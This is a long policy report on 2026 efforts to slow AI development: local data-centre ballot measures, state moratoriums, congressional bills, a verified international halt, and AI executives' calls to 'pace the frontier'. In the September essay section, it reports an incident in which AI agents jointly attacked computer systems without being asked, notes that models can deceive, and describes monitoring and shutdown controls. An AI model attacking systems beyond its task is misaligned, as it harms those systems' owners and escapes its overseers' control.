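CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data-centre construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states instead of ten. In Ohio, ten cities and villages voted on charter amendments backed by a group that opposes large data centres, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

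Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 percent of voters across all the ballot measures sided against the industry. Citizens' initiatives put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so many of these towns already had organised opponents. National opinion is less lopsided. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* cites a finding that 59 percent of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

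Voters complained mostly about electricity bills, but also about water, pollution and their lack of a say. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports complaints about the speed of construction. An organiser in Texas told Ruddock that rural voters resented hearing that there was no money for schools while data centres received billions.

These objections are to data centres, and a developer could resolve some of them by spending money. Amy Acton, the governor-elect of Ohio, wants a moratorium only until data centres meet conditions that include using union labour, paying their full utility costs and supplying their own energy. A rich company could accept those terms and keep training models. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies themselves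 accountable.

### State pauses

New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in July 2026, for up to a year. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause that spring, but the governor vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a project in Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also began pausing new grid approvals and state permits in August. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a stricter moratorium.

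*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) identifies nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, including 88.4 gigawatts in Texas. Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45 percent of planned capacity nationally was exposed to short-term moratoriums.

Thomas's percentage implies a national total of about 387 gigawatts. Another 69 gigawatts are in states where the winner wants to change tax breaks or other rules but has not backed a pause. That leaves roughly 160 gigawatts elsewhere, nearly three times the 56.7 under construction nationwide. Developers therefore have other places to build, but any that move must secure new land, permits and a grid connection. Many of the planned projects, in any state, would probably never have opened anyway.

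The governors promised pauses rather than bans, and most of the pauses would end when a legislature passes new rules. In Texas, where Republicans hold the state Senate by 19 to 12, divided government could prolong the pause, though it usually protects an industry from new restrictions. If Hinojosa can keep the pause going by executive action until the legislature agrees on protections, the pause will stay in place for as long as senators refuse to pass any.

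Utility regulators can slow data centre construction without a moratorium. Georgia's utility commission sets the terms on which Georgia Power serves data centres. Democrats won a majority on the commission, which had let work on the Vogtle nuclear plant continue. Developers have tried to avoid the wait for grid power by building gas plants on site, but those need air permits, often from officials who answer to the governor.

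### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest count. Heatmap continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Developers cancelled half of the $260 billion in projects between July and September. They disclose costs for only about 60 percent of projects, so the true total is probably higher.

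Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports a narrower count by the climate company Relae. For the same three months, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes delayed as well as blocked projects. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check the total. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that as late as February, the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations and found that most troubled projects were late rather than cancelled.

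| Source | Period in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News | January to September | At least $260 billion | Cancellations after local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | Blocked and delayed projects |
| Relae, in Johnson | July to September | 16 projects, up from 7 a year earlier | Projects stopped by local opposition |
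| McLaren | July to September | $64 billion | Planned investment halted |

Heatmap compares its $260 billion figure with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year. The comparison overstates the loss, because a project's cost is spread over several years and its developer may build it elsewhere. Developers have also begun to sue over refusals, with some success.

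Construction was still at a record in the first half of 2026. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that 7,481 megawatts were under construction in the main North American markets, up 25 percent in a year, and that customers had already leased 80 percent of it. Most of the cancellations in Heatmap's count came before building began, so they would affect working capacity only years later.

### The new Congress

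Democrats were on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 in the House, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). The law firm expects AI and data centres to feature prominently in Democrats' investigations. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, also predicts more oversight and enforcement, and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Congressional hearings can't stop a company from training a model, though they can embarrass it.

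Supporters of the airliner and the collider needed a new majority in Congress for every budget. An AI company can train a model without Congress's approval, so opponents who want to stop or slow it have to pass a law, which means winning every vote and getting the president's signature.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is optimistic that voters and governments could stop or slow frontier AI. Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans.

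President Trump is the larger obstacle. In September he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Even on Hashim's highest estimate, 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign, but concedes that nothing about Trump is certain. The Democrats may also disagree among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus on what to do.

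### The bills

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the main proposals before the election. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had the best-placed supporters, but many Democrats rejected it because it would override state AI laws. In November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would set a federal floor and add self-improving AI to the list of catastrophic risks. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs proposed a federal agency to set standards, and an "emergency switch" that would let the government shut down a model. Such a switch could stop a company's own service, but not copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

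Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest by proposing a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hashim and Irwin call this a radical position that is gaining support. To enforce such a ban, regulators would have to identify superintelligence before anyone has built it. If they waited for proof that a system was superintelligent, the ban's supporters would consider it too late. A limit on computation could cover harmless models, or become outdated as developers learned to build capable models with less computation. The race argument also applies, because an American law would not bind a Chinese company.

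Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about Anthropic's proposal, which they considered weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential bill on October 16, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the government might struggle to prove that a danger was imminent before anything had gone wrong. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

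The fight over state laws matters because a state may act first. On November 18 California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that calls for the power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on it with the legislature in January. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California. They could move some of their work, but few companies would want to give up the state's customers and engineers. If a federal law overrode the state's, they would not have to choose between complying and leaving.

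Hashim and colleagues also mention proposals to limit the share of computing power that companies devote to research. Unlike a pause on construction, such a limit would apply to chips that are already running. Regulators would need to see how a company used the chips, but research can look much like ordinary work for customers.

Export controls slow foreign rivals but don't restrict AI training in the United States. They could still help enforce a domestic law, because a developer that moved abroad to escape it would want American chips, and the US government could bar Nvidia from selling them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) links his statement to export-control legislation in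 the annual defence bill.

### What people want and what they expect

Americans worry about AI much more than they vote on it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". A month later, fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents to a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). Democrats still attacked their opponents over data centres, but Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably did not change many votes.

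Many people want AI slowed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never built, and only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development.

Pollsters seldom ask whether people think anyone could stop AI. More often, they ask about personal control. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. People who want a slowdown can still do nothing because they expect to fail, which is why many of the Oklahoma City residents who never complained about the sonic booms stayed quiet. A binding local ballot removes the doubt about whether opponents can succeed, at least for a single building.

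### A verified international halt

The most detailed plan for stopping AI worldwide is an international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the earlier example, and monitor runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models.

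Neither side would trust the other, so most of the plan concerns verification. Countries would track new chips from the few factories that make them and move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites. Inspectors would check how those chips were being used. A hidden cluster of 16 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

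The limit on training would not hold by itself. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs after

log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make such gains possible. This ban is its weakest point, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a new idea. AI research also needs less equipment than the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid.

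Critics also doubt that China would agree. Justin Curl, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests that Chinese leaders worry less about AI safety because they have stronger means of control. Time may also be short. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues as it is now. The journalist Kelsey Piper objects to giving up on laws and treaties for that reason, because the only hope left would be that companies restrain themselves.

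Others think a halt would do harm even if it worked. It would delay medical and scientific advances, and inspectors would need intrusive powers that a government could abuse. If the agreement collapsed, the countries that had cheated would be ahead, and the rest would rush to catch up.

In the earlier example of two racing countries, the choice to stop depends on verification. With a 10 percent risk of losing control, each country did best to copy its rival. Suppose one country thinks the probability that the other has stopped is p. Stopping is then worth −19(1 − p), and racing is worth −p − 10(1 − p). Stopping is better only if p is above 0.9, a level of confidence that any inspector would find hard to provide. If the risk of losing control were 20 percent, p would only have to be above 0.4. People who fear losing control of AI can therefore accept much weaker inspections than people who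 mainly fear losing the race.

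## Have AI companies stopped saying that AI cannot be slowed?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind changed their public position during 2026 and now say that AI development should go more slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written the most about it, still rejects a halt. There is little evidence that anyone's models are improving more slowly.

### "Fundamentally untenable"

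Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, was "fundamentally untenable". He also called humanity's encounter with powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which on its own could mean that AI is coming but people can still choose how fast.

He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that its invention was probably inevitable once people had the transistor, or even fire. He also made the race argument that even if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce any promise to do so.

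The point about the transistor does not establish when AI would be developed, and a slowdown would change that timing. His conclusion therefore depended on the race argument.

Amodei did propose a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He also thought much stronger action might be justified if evidence of imminent danger appeared. But he doubted that governments would accept even mild limits on something worth trillions of dollars a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called this his bleakest passage.

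Elsewhere in the essay he criticised the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity as both false and self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini make much the same point about the belief that AGI is inevitable.

### A request from 1,171 employees

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice-president for AI safety.

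They wrote that society might need the option to buy time, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. As in the earlier example of 100 backers, people who would accept a slowdown if enough others did can't act on that preference until they know the others exist, which they can learn from a public list of names. The list doesn't show how many employees declined to sign, and most of those who signed can't decide how fast their employers develop AI.

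OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further than the statement. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common while companies lacked shared safety standards.

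### The September essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents worked together to attack computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that more capable agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had written in January that new evidence of danger might justify stronger action, and he now thought he had that evidence.

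Amodei also explained why he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In January he had made a different objection, that nobody could enforce a slowdown, however useful it might be.

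He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

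Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what other companies did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, he thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. In his view, testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

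*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly Amodei's rivals endorsed him. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Ninety minutes later Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

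The executives had other reasons to agree that weekend. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. They may have wanted to avoid a crackdown and also believed what they wrote.

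### How much time can a lead buy?

In January Amodei had used the race argument to argue that slowing was untenable. By September he was using it to argue for a limit, warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how tight that limit could be. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and both countries' models now improve at the same pace. The Americans then cut their pace to a fraction s of today's, while China's becomes a fraction r. The lead lasts L ÷ (r − s) months, and by the time it runs out the Americans have gained

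L × (1 − s) ÷ (r − s)

months of extra time compared with going at full speed. The table assumes a 12-month lead and an American pace cut by half.

| China's pace | How long the lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters of today's | 48 months | 24 months |
| Half of today's | It does not run out | As long as both stay slow |

If China's pace doesn't change, the extra time equals the original lead, however sharply the Americans slow down. To get the second year that Amodei hoped for, they would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down. That helps explain why he asked Washington, in the same essay, to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold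 War script*.

The lead may also be much shorter than a year. Castillo and Chan (2026) note in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones. With a three-month lead, the first two rows of the table would give only three and six months of extra time.

But the calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Soviet designers got serious support for a nuclear-powered aircraft only after their country's spies learned of an American test flight. If Chinese developers are also responding to American models, or learning from them, an American slowdown would slow them too and the lead would last longer.

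### The White House accord and the hotline

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of checks:

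- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

None of these checks limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord also created no legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

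Trump also hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping in late September, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it wouldn't restrict what either country builds. Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

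### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He evidently thinks a single company could stop, so by "infeasible" he must mean stopping everyone.

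He proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally.

Over the year, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking Congress to require one. At first he saw no way to persuade China to stop, but he later proposed talks about lesser limits. He continued to support chip controls and oppose a halt. These positions are compatible because a slowdown that fits within America's lead doesn't need China's consent.

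But a slowdown that did need China's consent might be harder to enforce than a halt. If large training runs were banned, inspectors who found one would know it broke the agreement, whereas to enforce a slowdown they would have to judge whether the work was going too fast.

### Has anything slowed down?

OpenAI provided the most concrete example of restraint. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up sales and publicity by holding the model back, but it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers probably waited only weeks longer for an improvement.

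That month, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Slower releases don't necessarily mean slower development, because a company can use a model for its own research without selling it.

| Step | What had happened by early December 2026 | Does it limit how fast AI advances? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | 1,171 people signed | No, they asked for the tools to do so |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | No |
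| Hotline with China | The White House took steps to set it up | No |
| Embedded evaluators | They began work at Anthropic | No, but they could check whether a company kept to a limit |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI withheld it and later released another model | It delayed one release |
| Anthropic's speed limit | A 14-day version applied inside the company | Possibly, but its effect is unknown |

No published measurement appears to show that AI has advanced more slowly since September. METR finished its study of Anthropic in October, too soon to test most of these promises. If companies slow down, scores on broad indexes of AI capability should rise more slowly.

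### Rivals and regulatory capture

In the Senate hearings that Leach studied, industry witnesses used the language of inevitability and senators repeated it. In September 2026, however, the companies asked for a slowdown, and politicians answered with the race argument. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge if there were a moratorium, Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Johnson also thought AI companies could regulate themselves.

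David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, promoted the argument that slowing down would let rivals catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by winning requirements that only large companies can afford to meet.

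His two complaints are hard to reconcile. If slowing down hands China the lead, it does so whether the slowdown is voluntary or required by law. But the dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, and the results so far are mixed. Without any law, Anthropic let in evaluators and OpenAI gave up a release. Altman also promised to let in evaluators, and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Neither company appears to have announced that it is training models more slowly.

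The antitrust problem is real, because the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, so that the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

### Who would pay the evaluators?

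Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to companies designing their own supervision. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have these supervisors only because the government requires them, under threat of enormous fines.

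Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply to join the company, and evaluators who earned the same would probably depend on money from its investors. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American business.

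Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and he included this requirement in the law he proposed in November. This would address Karpf's point about legal force, but it would not settle the question of pay unless the law also specified who employed the evaluators and when they could take a job with a company they had checked. METR's work at Anthropic shows another limit, because the company kept most of the best evidence out of the public report.

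Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making everyone adopt tests it already runs. A rule that helps the company that proposed it can still be good, but legislators have reason to get advice from people who don't stand to gain from the rule.

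### The Chinese response

Chinese officials and state media treated the September essay as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

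Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) complained that the same American companies were still expanding their computing power and speeding up new models and plans to sell shares. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the dispute, but American spending on data centres has kept rising.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its development. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as hoping his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

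Amodei's answer to such objections is that both countries would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties show that rivals can accept limits while they compete, but they left the two sides roughly equal. An equal speed limit on AI would keep the United States ahead while it lasted. China would have more reason to accept one if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than they feared coming second.

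There are some signs of concern in Beijing. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. But neither government is likely to slow down simply because it trusts the other to do the same. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too".

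### Did earlier promoters ask to be slowed?

None of the main promoters of the cancelled programmes appears to have asked for a slowdown because the technology was dangerous. Supporters of the nuclear-powered bomber wanted President Eisenhower to speed it up. The Super Collider's scientific leaders rejected a smaller machine, and President Clinton's budget slowed its schedule. Utilities postponed reactors for lack of customers or money.

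The nearest parallel is Stephen Enke's attempt in 1966 to slow the American supersonic airliner and Concorde together. But Enke was a government economist who had not promoted the American plane. President Kennedy had promoted it, and he didn't ask for a slower pace. He told Congress at the start which problems would justify ending the programme, much as Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it could not build AI safely.

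These programmes therefore can't show whether a request from a technology's own builders makes lasting limits more likely. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists made such a request, publicly asking their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety principles, and the work resumed under new rules. The biologists had asked for a short delay, before their research had produced an industry. Frontier AI companies would have to hold back products that already earn billions of dollars, and Anthropic now also has public shareholders who expect it to grow.
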